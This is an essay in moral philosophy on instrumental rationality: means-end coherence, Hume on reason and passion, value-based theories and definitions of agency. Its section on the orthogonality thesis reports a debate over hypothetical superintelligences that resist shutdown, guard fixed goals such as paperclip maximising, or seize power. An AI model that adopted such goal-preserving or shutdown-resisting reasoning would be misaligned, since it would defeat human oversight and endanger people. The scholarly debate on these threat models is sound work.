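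One might say that the man can't really have intended to live. Kant appears to support this when he says that whoever wills an end wills the means, and that this is analytic, or true by virtue of what willing is. If that is literally true, nobody can be incoherent by intending an end and neglecting the means, and a few philosophers accept this conclusion.

Kant used the principle that whoever wills the end wills the means to explain hypothetical imperatives, which command an action as a means to something one wills, such as "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test." (A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone who is drowning, applies whatever one's ends are.) Kant thought that imperatives address a will that can disobey them, so one that nobody could break would be pointless. He also qualified the principle with the words "so far as reason has decisive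 influence on his actions". He is therefore probably best understood as claiming that someone who wills the end but not the means is *irrational*.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, explains why the literal claim is tempting. If a man doesn't reach for the glass on his desk, it is hard to believe that his end is to drink from it now. Even then, Raz thinks, we would have to know that he felt no conflict or guilt about not reaching for it before we could rule that end out. We can recognize larger ends in many more ways. The writer keeps her Sundays free, turns down other work and feels sick when anyone mentions her deadline, so she clearly still intends to finish, even though she hasn't asked for leave.

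### Narrow and wide readings

There are two main ways to state the requirement:

- **Narrow:** if you intend the end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- **Wide:** rationality requires you either to intend the means, or to drop the end, or to drop the belief.

The narrow reading is closer to ordinary advice, but it has ugly consequences if people ought to do what rationality requires. Way imagines a student who intends to pass a class and believes that he must cheat to do so. On the narrow reading, he ought to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a worse example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that she must use a cleaver to do so. If her failure to intend to use one shows that she is ignoring a reason, she gave herself that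 reason just by adopting a murderous end.

The difficulty also arises for ends that aren't wicked. If intending an end gave a person a reason to take the means, then, as *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) explains, she could create reasons by an act of will for something she previously had no reason to do. Tenenbaum would acquire a reason to order marble merely by deciding to put up his monument to Fries. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most think it is impossible.

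An alternative view is that people ought to take the necessary means only to ends that they *ought* to pursue. This avoids bootstrapping but misses some of the clearest failures of instrumental rationality. Way describes a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. He still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means. So does someone who has chosen the beach over equally attractive mountains, although it was never true that she ought to go to the beach. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* argues that the alternative view cannot account for what is rational about reasoning well towards a bad end.

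On the wide reading, the student goes wrong if he intends to pass and believes he must cheat to do so, but doesn't intend to cheat. He can put this right by giving up on passing. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* uses the example of someone who wants to poison a rich aunt. It may be true that he ought (if he wants to kill her, to use cyanide), where "ought" covers everything in the brackets, but it doesn't follow that he ought to use cyanide.

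Raz thinks the student has a reason to intend to cheat after all. If the student has a reason to do one of several things, Raz says, he has a reason to do each of them, since any one would satisfy it. Broome replies with an example. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You have a reason to do one or the other, but that gives you no reason whatever to kill yourself. Raz's defenders can say that you do have such a reason, and that this sounds odd only because other reasons so heavily outweigh it. Broome's view seems more natural, since even a very slight reason to stay alive would settle the matter.

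Ends that a person can't give up pose a harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a ruler who can't drop either his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires intending to kill his rival. He can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending the murder. If he ought to comply, and people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. Bratman answers that the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern one's own life, and lapses when a person can't revise his ends. But a ruler who doesn't know that his end is fixed might deliberate carefully before deciding on murder, and that looks like self-government.

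The best-known objection to the wide reading is that it treats every way of resolving the incoherence as equally good. Suppose the writer dreads asking for leave and, with no new evidence, persuades herself that she can finish the book without it. Her attitudes are now coherent, but she has not reasoned well. Giving up the book also seems more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

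A defender can reply that the writer's wishful belief breaks a different rule, that she should follow her evidence. On this view, the means-end requirement only identifies a bad combination of attitudes and needn't rank the ways of fixing it. This is a good reply about the belief, but it is less clear that it explains why dropping an end feels like an escape. That feeling may just reflect that people usually have some reason for the ends they adopt.

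### What kind of fault is it?

The simplest explanation is that people ought to be coherent, just as they ought to look after their children, and so the writer is doing something she ought not to do. Anyone who holds this view should be able to say what reason there is to be coherent. One suggestion is that an end takes up attention, since a person keeps checking her progress towards it, and that attention is wasted if she won't take the means. Bratman suggests that the reason lies in self-government.

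It is hard to find a reason that always counts against intending an end and neglecting the means. People may well have good reason to be disposed to take the means to their ends, but a reason to have a disposition isn't always a reason to act on it. Broome thought for a while that rationality always gives people reasons. By 2005 he had become agnostic, and in *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he reports that he can find no satisfactory argument that it does.

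Perhaps incoherence is instead a sign that at least one of the attitudes goes against the person's reasons. That is plausible for two contradictory beliefs, because the evidence can't adequately support both, but it is less plausible for intentions. Suppose you may go to the supermarket today but don't have to, and you know that going requires getting on your bicycle now. You have sufficient reason to intend to go, and it would also be fine not to intend to get on the bicycle. Intending to go without intending to get on the bicycle is still incoherent, even though each attitude is permissible by itself.

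Niko Kolodny thinks the pressure comes from what the agent believes about her reasons. When a friend tells the writer that she is being irrational, the friend is pointing out that, given her own beliefs, she should change something. This account fits the writer, who thinks she ought to ask for leave. It fits less well with a woman who knows she ought to abandon her plan to kill her boss but poisons the office coffee anyway, believing that to be the only way to carry it out. She defies her own judgement, but she avoids one kind of incoherence, since she takes the means she thinks her end requires.

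#### Inconsistent beliefs

Cognitivists trace the fault to the writer's beliefs. On the strongest version, intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The argument is then as follows:

1. The writer intends to finish the book, so she believes that she will finish it.
2. She believes that she will finish only if she intends to ask for leave.
3. If she draws the conclusion, she will believe that she intends to ask for leave.
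4. She doesn't intend to ask, and if she knows this about herself, her beliefs conflict.

This would make means-end incoherence a familiar kind of mistake. But people can intend to do something without believing that they will. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he tends to ride past it without thinking. The writer could intend to finish even if she thought she had only a 50% chance of doing so.

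R. Jay Wallace's version requires only that the writer believe it is *possible* for her to finish. If she realises that she doesn't intend to ask for leave, and that she can't finish without intending it, she should conclude that finishing is impossible. This helps with the cyclist, but both versions rely on her knowing her own intentions. She might sincerely but wrongly think that she intends to ask, in which case her beliefs would be consistent even though she had neglected the means.

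Raz doubts that a false belief could be what is wrong with someone who intends an end but neglects the means. Believing that an impossible thing is possible is usually harmful because people waste effort on it. A man who takes no steps towards his end doesn't waste that effort, so Raz calls neglecting the means "his saving grace".

#### A malfunction

Raz himself thinks incoherence shows that a person's capacity to act on what she takes to be reasons isn't working properly. The fault is in the process, not the result. If a poisoner never gets round to buying the poison, everyone is better off, but he can't take credit for it, and he is still a less effective agent than he might have been.

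He separates this from the question of what reasons people have for taking means. Those reasons come from the value of what the means would make possible, whether or not anyone has adopted it as an end. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career. She has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old even though feeding him isn't one of her ends. Adopting an end can still make a difference if the end is worthwhile. For a woman who has set out to run a marathon every day in August, today's run matters a great deal, though it would be a minor experience for anyone else.

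The "myth" in Raz's title is the belief that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. A teacher who believes he should care about teaching well, but can't bring himself to, is weak-willed. So is a teacher who cares but never writes the comments he thinks his students need. The first has failed to adopt an end and the second has failed to take a means, but Raz thinks they fall short of the same standard.

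This explains why incoherence is a defect even when it does no harm, but it explains less well why the writer feels she has to change something. A man with poor eyesight has a capacity that works badly, but nobody tells him he must give up one of his attitudes. And although weakness of will can cause both of the teacher's failures, we can recognise the second from his intentions and beliefs alone, without knowing whether he thinks he ought to teach well. That seems enough to make it a distinct failure.

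#### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Brunero starts from the idea that a belief succeeds if it is true and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. The writer doesn't intend to ask for leave. If she is right that she will finish only if she intends to ask, she won't finish, and her intention to finish will fail. If she does finish, her belief was false. So at least one of these attitudes has to fail.

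This explanation covers good and bad ends alike, and it shows why any of the three repairs removes the incoherence. It also doesn't require the writer to know what she intends. But attitudes that can't all succeed are sometimes reasonable. A historian may believe every statement in her book and still sensibly believe that it contains a mistake. Raz argues similarly that we all know some of our beliefs are false, and that learning that a set of them is contradictory doesn't tell us which to give up. Brunero therefore needs to explain why a conflict among three attitudes is worse than a conflict among thousands. Part of the answer may be that the writer can easily see and resolve her conflict, whereas the historian could resolve hers only by abandoning her book.

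### The tortoise on the windowsill

Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 in which a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to agree that if the first two statements are true, the third must be. The tortoise adds this to its list of premises and still refuses to draw the conclusion. More premises of the same kind don't help, because the tortoise is unwilling to infer anything from them.

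The man in the burning hotel could be a practical version of Lewis Carroll's tortoise. Suppose we urge him to adopt another end, that of taking the means to his ends. He could agree, sincerely intend to be instrumentally rational, and go on singing. He doesn't take the means to the ends he already has, so adding another won't change what he does.

Peter Railton uses the argument to answer a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational at all. She seems to be asking whether being rational would serve her ends, so she is already committed to instrumental rationality. The regress is supposed to show that this commitment can't be just another end she could drop. But the sceptic can agree that it isn't an end, and may instead regard it as a capacity she has and ask why she should use it.

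James Dreier goes further, concluding that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He argues that we can't give a reason to someone who refuses to connect means with ends, so accepting the means-end principle is a condition of being open to reasons at all.

The inference is doubtful, because a condition for being able to respond to reasons needn't determine what the reasons are. The man on the windowsill can't act on any reason to leave until he connects leaving with using the window, but that doesn't settle whether he should leave because he wants to live, because his life is valuable or because his children need him. The same argument would also give the wrong result about belief. People who never draw conclusions from premises are hard to persuade of anything, but smoke in the corridor is still evidence of a fire even if they refuse to infer that there is one.

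### The requirement and expected utility

Way notes that philosophers often treat expected utility theory as a development of the idea that rational people satisfy their desires as fully as they can. The theory can guide choices in many cases where the means-end requirement cannot. Suppose a man has good reason to take a job in Alaska that would earn him $3,000. He can fly there for $4,000 or sail there free on a merchant ship. Neither route is necessary, so he could intend to take either without being incoherent. According to expected utility theory, he should not fly, because he would lose $1,000. The theory can also take account of the chance that the ship will arrive late.

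But expected utility theory has no place for intentions, as the example of the two equally good trains to the archive showed. Suppose the writer intends to take the coast train and believes that she will take it only if she now intends to book a seat, but doesn't intend to book. On Thursday she ends up on the inland train. She was incoherent for as long as she kept her intention to take the coast train, and would not have been if she had dropped it. Expected utility theory gives no grounds for criticising her in either case, because the table of acts, states and outcomes is the same whether or not she kept the intention.

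Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 example of Professor Procrastinate separates the two standards further. An editor has asked him to review a book, and he ought to write the review. He can't write it unless he accepts the invitation, but if he accepts, he very probably won't write it. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, a promised review that never arrives is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If he gives himself a 10% chance of writing the review, accepting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so he should decline. A colleague with a 90% chance of writing it would have an expected utility of +8 from accepting, and should accept.

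Suppose he also believes that he will write the review only if he now intends to accept. If he does as he intends about accepting, there are four possibilities:

| What Procrastinate does | By the means-end requirement | By expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to write the review and accepts | Coherent | Worse choice (−8) |
| Intends to write the review and declines | Incoherent | Better choice (0) |
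| Gives up the intention and declines | Coherent | Better choice (0) |
| Gives up the intention but accepts anyway | Coherent | Worse choice (−8 or lower) |

He meets both standards only by giving up the intention and declining. (A cognitivist who thinks that intending involves believing one will succeed would say that he can't be in either of the top two rows while he expects to fail.)

Some philosophers think this excuses him too easily. Benjamin Kiesewetter points out that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, then he can't do everything he ought to do. One way to avoid this is to say that he ought to accept, since he is capable of writing the review afterwards.

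The calculation treated Procrastinate's future laziness as a fact to predict, just as the sophisticated chooser treats her own future choices when she books her hotel room. If he could write the review this afternoon, accepting and writing it would be a single option worth 10, and his record of missed deadlines would be a poor excuse for declining. If he can't start until next month and has no way to bind himself, deciding now won't make him write it then, so he should decline and let the editor ask someone else.

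## Can reasoning settle which ends to have?

A writer who intends to finish her book, but doesn't intend to ask for the leave she needs, can become coherent by asking for leave or by giving up the book. The means-end requirement doesn't tell her which to do. She may want to know whether the book is worth finishing and expect to find out by thinking about it. David Hume held that such thinking can neither justify nor condemn an end, and instrumentalists usually claim him as their founder.

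### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gives two arguments that reason can't oppose the passions, his word for desires, aversions and emotions.

One of Hume's arguments is that reason alone can't move anyone to act. Reasoning either relates ideas to one another, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the total wouldn't move him if he didn't care about paying. Learning that one thing causes another also makes no difference to someone who cares about neither. Hume infers that reason alone can't stop an action either, because only an opposite impulse could do that.

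The other argument is about representation:

1. A state of mind can be contrary to reason only if it can be false.
2. It can be false only if it represents something, as a belief represents the world.
3. Passions don't represent anything. A man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.
4. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

Hume concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. He says that when a passion rests on a false belief about what exists or which means will work, only the belief is unreasonable, strictly speaking, though people may call the passion unreasonable too.

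Hume holds that some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When the writer stays at her desk and misses a party, reason may seem to be restraining her desire, but in his view her calm desire for the book has outweighed a more violent desire for company.

The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept. The writer may be angry *with* her editor *about* a missing chapter, and her anger is misplaced if she lost the chapter herself. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that fear is fitting when danger is imminent and irrational when one knows there is none. A man with a phobia may be terrified of a spider he knows is harmless, contrary to Hume's view that a passion gives way as soon as we see the mistake behind it. His fear can't be blamed on a false belief.

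Later philosophers have restated the argument using the idea of "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so a person should give it up if she finds that it doesn't. But someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday has no reason to drop the intention when she notices that she hasn't been yet. She will normally try to make the world match it by going.

This version is more convincing, but it shows only that intentions can't be false. There could still be good and bad reasons for them. Wallace and Kiesewetter also observe that reasoning about what to believe already depends on norms, since it is about what the evidence supports. Anyone who distrusts norms for ends therefore has to explain why norms for belief deserve more trust.

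### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

An instrumentalist thinks that reason can't criticise a person's ultimate ends but does require her to take the means to them. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume's arguments rule out even this requirement. If reason can't produce or oppose any passion, it can't require someone who wants an end to want the means.

Suppose a man wants a persimmon and works out that he can have the one on top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desires, but still doesn't want to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call him irrational. On Millgram's reading, Hume would call him only unusual. Most people who want an end come to want the means, but someone who doesn't has made no mistake. This reading fits Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, since a slave can't force his masters to want new things.

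Some scholars, including Kieran Setiya, reject this reading, but it does explain why Hume allows people to prefer their own lesser good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who holds a desire-based theory can criticise a man who chooses his own ruin against his strongest desires, even if the man has no false beliefs. But Hume says that such a choice isn't contrary to reason.

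Millgram doesn't think the arguments would persuade anyone who already believed in practical reasoning, since such a person would call it a third kind of reasoning, alongside mathematics and the discovery of facts. Millgram traces Hume's confidence to his theory that thoughts are like pictures, which get their content by resembling what they came from. Writing "belief" across the top of a landscape picture doesn't turn it into a belief, but only adds writing to the sky. If thoughts work this way, it is hard to see how one could both represent the world and direct action. Few philosophers now accept the picture theory, so instrumentalists need another argument.

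Instrumentalists also need to explain why reason should govern means and nothing else. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, observes that once we accept one norm of this sort, there seems to be no principled ground for refusing others. He rejects the instrumental norm too. He argues that a genuine norm must be one we could reasonably expect people to follow and one they could violate, and that no interpretation of the instrumental norm meets both conditions. Instead, he thinks each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means. Instrumentalism is therefore less of a natural default than it looks, because instrumentalists have to defend it against people who accept fewer norms as well as people who accept more.

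### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Hume asked whether ends can conflict with reason. Much of the modern debate is instead about whether people's reasons come from their desires or from what is worth achieving. Parfit (2001) describes this as a contrast between desire-based and value-based theories.

Parfit's best-known example against desire-based theories is a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. He cares about pain on a Tuesday while he feels it, and he doesn't think that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will feel it.

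Suppose a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday, his dentist offers to treat him on Tuesday without an anaesthetic, or on Wednesday with one, which would leave only a slight ache. He chooses Tuesday. If his reasons depend on his strongest present desires, he has chosen correctly. His choice is also consistent with expected utility theory, since he gives Tuesday's pain a utility of zero. On a value-based theory, he has a reason to avoid agony on any day of the week because of what agony is like.

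One could argue that the man is incoherent over time, since he would pay £5 on Monday to move his appointment from Wednesday to Tuesday, and several hundred pounds on Tuesday morning to move it back. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that Sharon Street, who defends the man's rationality, accepts that his earlier and later selves are in conflict in this version of the story. But the main problem is that he would suffer agony to avoid an ache, and he would do so even if the dentist refused to change appointments and he paid nothing.

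A desire-based theorist could count the man's future desires. By Tuesday he will want the pain to stop more than he wants anything else, and this might give him a reason on Monday to book the other appointment. That is the right answer, but avoiding Tuesday's agony isn't among his ends on Monday, so the theory now goes beyond saying that people should pursue the ends they currently have. It also needs a rule about which future desires count, since a woman of twenty who finds yachts ridiculous doesn't obviously have to start saving because she will want one at fifty.

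The theorist could instead insist that the man has no reason on Monday to avoid the agony, and add that our reactions to someone so strange are unreliable. That position is consistent, but I put little weight on the man's strangeness. He is a better counterexample than the madman who wants a nuclear war, because nobody else's interests are involved and he will agree on Tuesday morning that he chose badly.

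### Working out what a good book would be

If people have reasons that don't come from their desires, some of their thinking about ends may be an attempt to find those reasons. Instrumentalists reply that such thinking is a search for means to an end the person already has.

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, and Aurel Kolnai replied in a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". David Wiggins and Henry Richardson developed the idea that people often start with a vague end and have to specify it. For example, the writer wants to write a good book about her grandmother's village. It could be a history that a scholar would trust or a memoir that her cousins would read in one sitting. Until she decides, she doesn't know whether she needs more time in the archive or with her aunt. Richardson thinks she can decide rationally by looking for the version that fits best with her other ends,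 revising those too if necessary.

The instrumentalist can say that writing the history is a means to writing a good book, in the way that a part is a means to the whole. This stretches the word "means", since the history would be the whole book. A better reply is that she also wants to please her cousins, be accurate and finish within a year, and is looking for the book that best satisfies these desires.

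This redescription succeeds if her other desires favour one version. If they don't, the instrumentalist has to say that she picks arbitrarily or discovers a preference she had all along. The writer is more likely to think she is judging which book would be better. She could be wrong, but listing desires that fail to settle the question doesn't explain her judgement.

People can also revise an end by pursuing it. Millgram calls one form of this practical induction, which Buckareff describes in a review as the practical counterpart of ordinary induction. Suppose the writer expected to hate archive work, enjoys her first three visits, and concludes that such work is worth doing. An instrumentalist could explain this fairly well by saying that she already wanted pleasure and has only learned what gives it to her. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* also describes cases in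 which someone learns what the things she wants are really like, finds that they are incompatible, and has to revise her desires. If the writer discovers that her village was complicit in a crime, she may no longer be able to want both an honest book and an affectionate tribute. She can rank these desires without appealing to value, but she may also ask which one is worth keeping.

### Finding something to care about

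In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz describes how a person can adopt an end because having it serves another end. Suppose a retired teacher is bored and wants something to live for. He considers several projects and takes up restoring the village's church organ. Schmidtz calls an end like finding something to live for "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

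The organ has to become an end in itself. If the teacher kept treating it only as a cure for boredom, he would give it up for any pastime that worked slightly better, and he wouldn't have found something to live for.

The instrumentalist's redescription largely succeeds here, because the teacher wanted a purpose and acquiring a new end was a means to it. But the instrumentalist can then no longer claim that people cannot reach ultimate ends by reasoning, since the teacher used means-end reasoning to reach an end that he now pursues for its own sake.

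The reasoning shows that it would be good for him to *care* about the organ, but not that the organ is worth restoring. In the toxin puzzle, a million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. If a billionaire offered to pay the teacher to develop a passion for counting gravel, the money would be an excellent reason to acquire the passion, if he could, but it wouldn't make gravel any more worth counting. He probably couldn't just decide to care, either, though he could spend time with people who do and hope to pick up their enthusiasm.

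### Coming to value something

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who want to acquire a value that they don't yet understand. For example, a student who finds classical music dull takes a course because she suspects there is something in the music to appreciate. She can't give the reasons that a music lover would give. If she says she is doing it for a good grade or to impress a friend, she leaves out what she hopes for. Callard thinks she acts for a "proleptic" reason, one that she grasps only in part and expects to grasp better later.

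According to the instrumentalist, the student already wants to become someone who loves music, and the course is a means to that end. But if that were all she wanted, a pill that made her love music would do just as well, or better if it were cheaper than the course. She would probably refuse the pill, because she wants to come to love music by hearing what is good in it.

The instrumentalist can build this into the desire and say that she wants to come to appreciate music through understanding it. That explains why she takes the course and refuses the pill, but not why she believes at the end of the year that she used to be missing something. On a desire-based theory, her tastes have changed and she now has new reasons to attend concerts, while on a value-based theory she may have discovered reasons that were there all along.

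The student's feeling that she is making progress doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because a recruit to a cult also feels that he is gradually learning to see what matters. But the comparison also raises a problem for the instrumentalist. Most people think that the recruit is mistaken and the student isn't, and an instrumentalist who treats both as changes of taste has to explain the difference in some other way. Perhaps the recruit would reject his new desires if he knew more facts.

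### Choosing an experience that will change one's preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual method of comparing outcomes fails for some choices. Her examples are having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it, and it may also change what they want.

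The first effect makes it hard for someone to assign a utility to the outcome. An instrumentalist can reply that a prospective parent doesn't need to know what parenthood is like, only how likely she is to be satisfied with it, and that other parents can tell her something about this. That reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but the vampires may all report that they love being vampires only because the bite made them love it, so their testimony doesn't show whether someone should want to become one.

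Suppose the writer is deciding whether to have a child, and that the utilities are as follows:

| | By her present preferences | By the preferences she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Don't have a child | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Averaging the columns gives 0.6 for having a child and 0.45 for not having one. But the unit of each scale is arbitrary. If she multiplied the first column by 10, which would still represent her present preferences correctly, the averages would be 1.95 and 3.6, and the recommendation would reverse. She would need a way to compare the strength of her present desires with that of desires she doesn't have yet, and neither set of preferences provides one.

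Paul suggests that she could instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. The instrumentalist can accept this as one more preference, and can add that people have preferences about which preferences to have. If the writer would like to be a person who loves her child, or dreads losing interest in her work, that may settle the matter. If she has no such higher-order preference, or has several that conflict, the instrumentalist's account doesn't help her choose. A value-based theorist can at least say what she might be trying to find out, though she could know that both lives would be good and still not know which to choose.

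### Intelligence and final goals

These examples all concern people, who can be unsure of what they want. Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent would not have to end up with sensible goals. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at means-end reasoning, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. So the only final goal of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every domain, could be to count the grains of sand on a beach or make as many paperclips as possible.

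The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Some artificial systems might not have anything like human beliefs and desires.

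The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom acknowledges that it might still be very hard to build an intelligent system with some particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this modest claim to a much stronger one and so exaggerate the chance that AI will be hostile. The criticism is fair against anyone who makes that move, because the possibility of a sand-counting superintelligence doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build one.

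In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human existence as having two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

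In the premise about control, Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" to mean human-like general intelligence, but more of it. People can step back from a task and ask whether it matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. In the premise about goals, "intelligence" means only the ability to reach a given goal. A program that plays superb chess within the rules has this ability, but they doubt that it could threaten anyone, since it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win by seizing the power supply or killing its opponents. They ask why a system that could think of these things would not also ask whether winning was worth it.

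Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a superintelligent player of the board game Go. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but apparently don't expect it to realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually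 produce more, so it will rarely switch.

The paperclip maximiser might change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser and its paperclips, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems. The maximiser accepts for the sake of the paperclips. Like the retired teacher, it acquires a new final end because having that end serves the old one.

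Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought could be "accessible" to the Go player. The player can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, since a superintelligence can consider anything that people can. Whether it would conclude that it is bad depends on whether that is true and on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the claim may be false. If it means "causing suffering", the player could accept the claim and not care. In an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a commenter similarly says that agents can consider a proposition without being moved by it.

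This seems to answer the charge of ambiguity. Müller and Cannon are right that an agent able to outwit humanity could also reflect on its goals. But according to the orthogonality thesis, reflection need not lead intelligent agents to the same goals, and an ability to reflect doesn't show otherwise. Müller and Cannon also consider an AI that sees what it ought to do but lacks the motivation to do it, though they say that this would need substantial further argument. People sometimes keep reading a detective story when they know they should be working, which suggests that it is at least possible to see what one ought to do without being motivated to do it.

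Häggström's argument is limited because it assumes that the agent has a definite final goal by which it can judge every alternative. One commenter in the online discussion compares such an agent to a traveller with a map and satellite navigation, and a human being to a traveller who is lost. Another objects that this describes only systems with an explicit utility function that they keep when they improve themselves. The writer deciding what would make her book good has no finished standard to judge it by, and an artificial agent with similarly vague goals might also revise them as it went along.

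Häggström also concedes that the paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if discovering them would compel the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that he can't assume a permanently stable goal when arguing against someone who thinks they do. Even if they do hold, humans might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour their survival.

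The orthogonality thesis does not settle the dispute between desire-based and value-based theories, because it concerns which goals an intelligent agent *could* have and pursue, whereas those theories concern what the agent would have *reason* to do. A value-based theorist can accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and say that it has overwhelming reason to leave people alone but will never act on that reason. A desire-based theorist can say that it has no such reason, though people would still have every reason to stop it.

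## Is an agent more than a good means-end reasoner?

A machine that pursues paperclips with great skill but never evaluates whether they are worth having seems to be an agent. If it is, perhaps agency is only skill in pursuing goals, and the writer who worries about what her book should be is doing something agency doesn't require.

### Thin definitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of this kind. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could study its circuits or its program, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a good move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. He thought anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact inside it to discover about whether it has them.

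The assumption that something has beliefs and desires has to improve our predictions. Dennett joked that we could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, but we could already predict that it wouldn't move. With people, the assumption improves our predictions enormously. If a writer tells a friend on the phone that she will bring her typescript at six, the friend can predict where several hundred sheets of paper will be that evening. A physicist would need an impossibly long calculation to do the same.

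Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to model the world, use the model to evaluate the likely results of different acts, and reliably perform the act with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus weighs the exercise against the risk of rain. A thermostat does not meet these requirements because it responds to the temperature without comparing alternatives.

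There are good reasons to use such a minimal definition. It can be applied to people, animals and machines without first deciding which of them are conscious or have worthwhile goals. It also suits Adlam and colleagues, who want to show that a purely quantum system can't be an agent, because a system that fails a minimal test also fails any more demanding test that includes it. They argue that an agent has to copy its model to try out different acts, and that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

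The two accounts differ on a machine that looks up every response in a huge table. Dennett's method could predict the machine's behaviour, though the machine never models anything. Adlam and colleagues reply that no realistic agent could work this way, because the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals. They also cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system capable of long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model. If that is right, the two accounts will usually coincide for sophisticated agents.

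### What makes something an option?

Decision theory doesn't explain which acts belong in a decision table. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz illustrates this difficulty with Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't find out which. She should obviously give drug A.

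Yet Jill *can* cure the patient, since the drug that would do it is in front of her. If "cure the patient" were one of the acts in her table, it would have the highest expected utility. It doesn't belong there because she doesn't know which drug she would have to give.

The same reasoning casts doubt on "give drug A", since someone may have put another drug in the packet. Even "open the packet" might not be available, because she might be about to have a seizure. Schwarz concludes that we evaluate people's choices as if they were choosing among special acts of "willing" that are always available to them and that they can always identify.

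We also evaluate choices as if nothing had caused them, considering only what they would lead to. Suppose Jack can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that doesn't give him a reason to hire it. If the world is deterministic, though, the past and the laws of nature together determine what he will do, so we can't consistently hold both fixed while imagining that he chooses differently.

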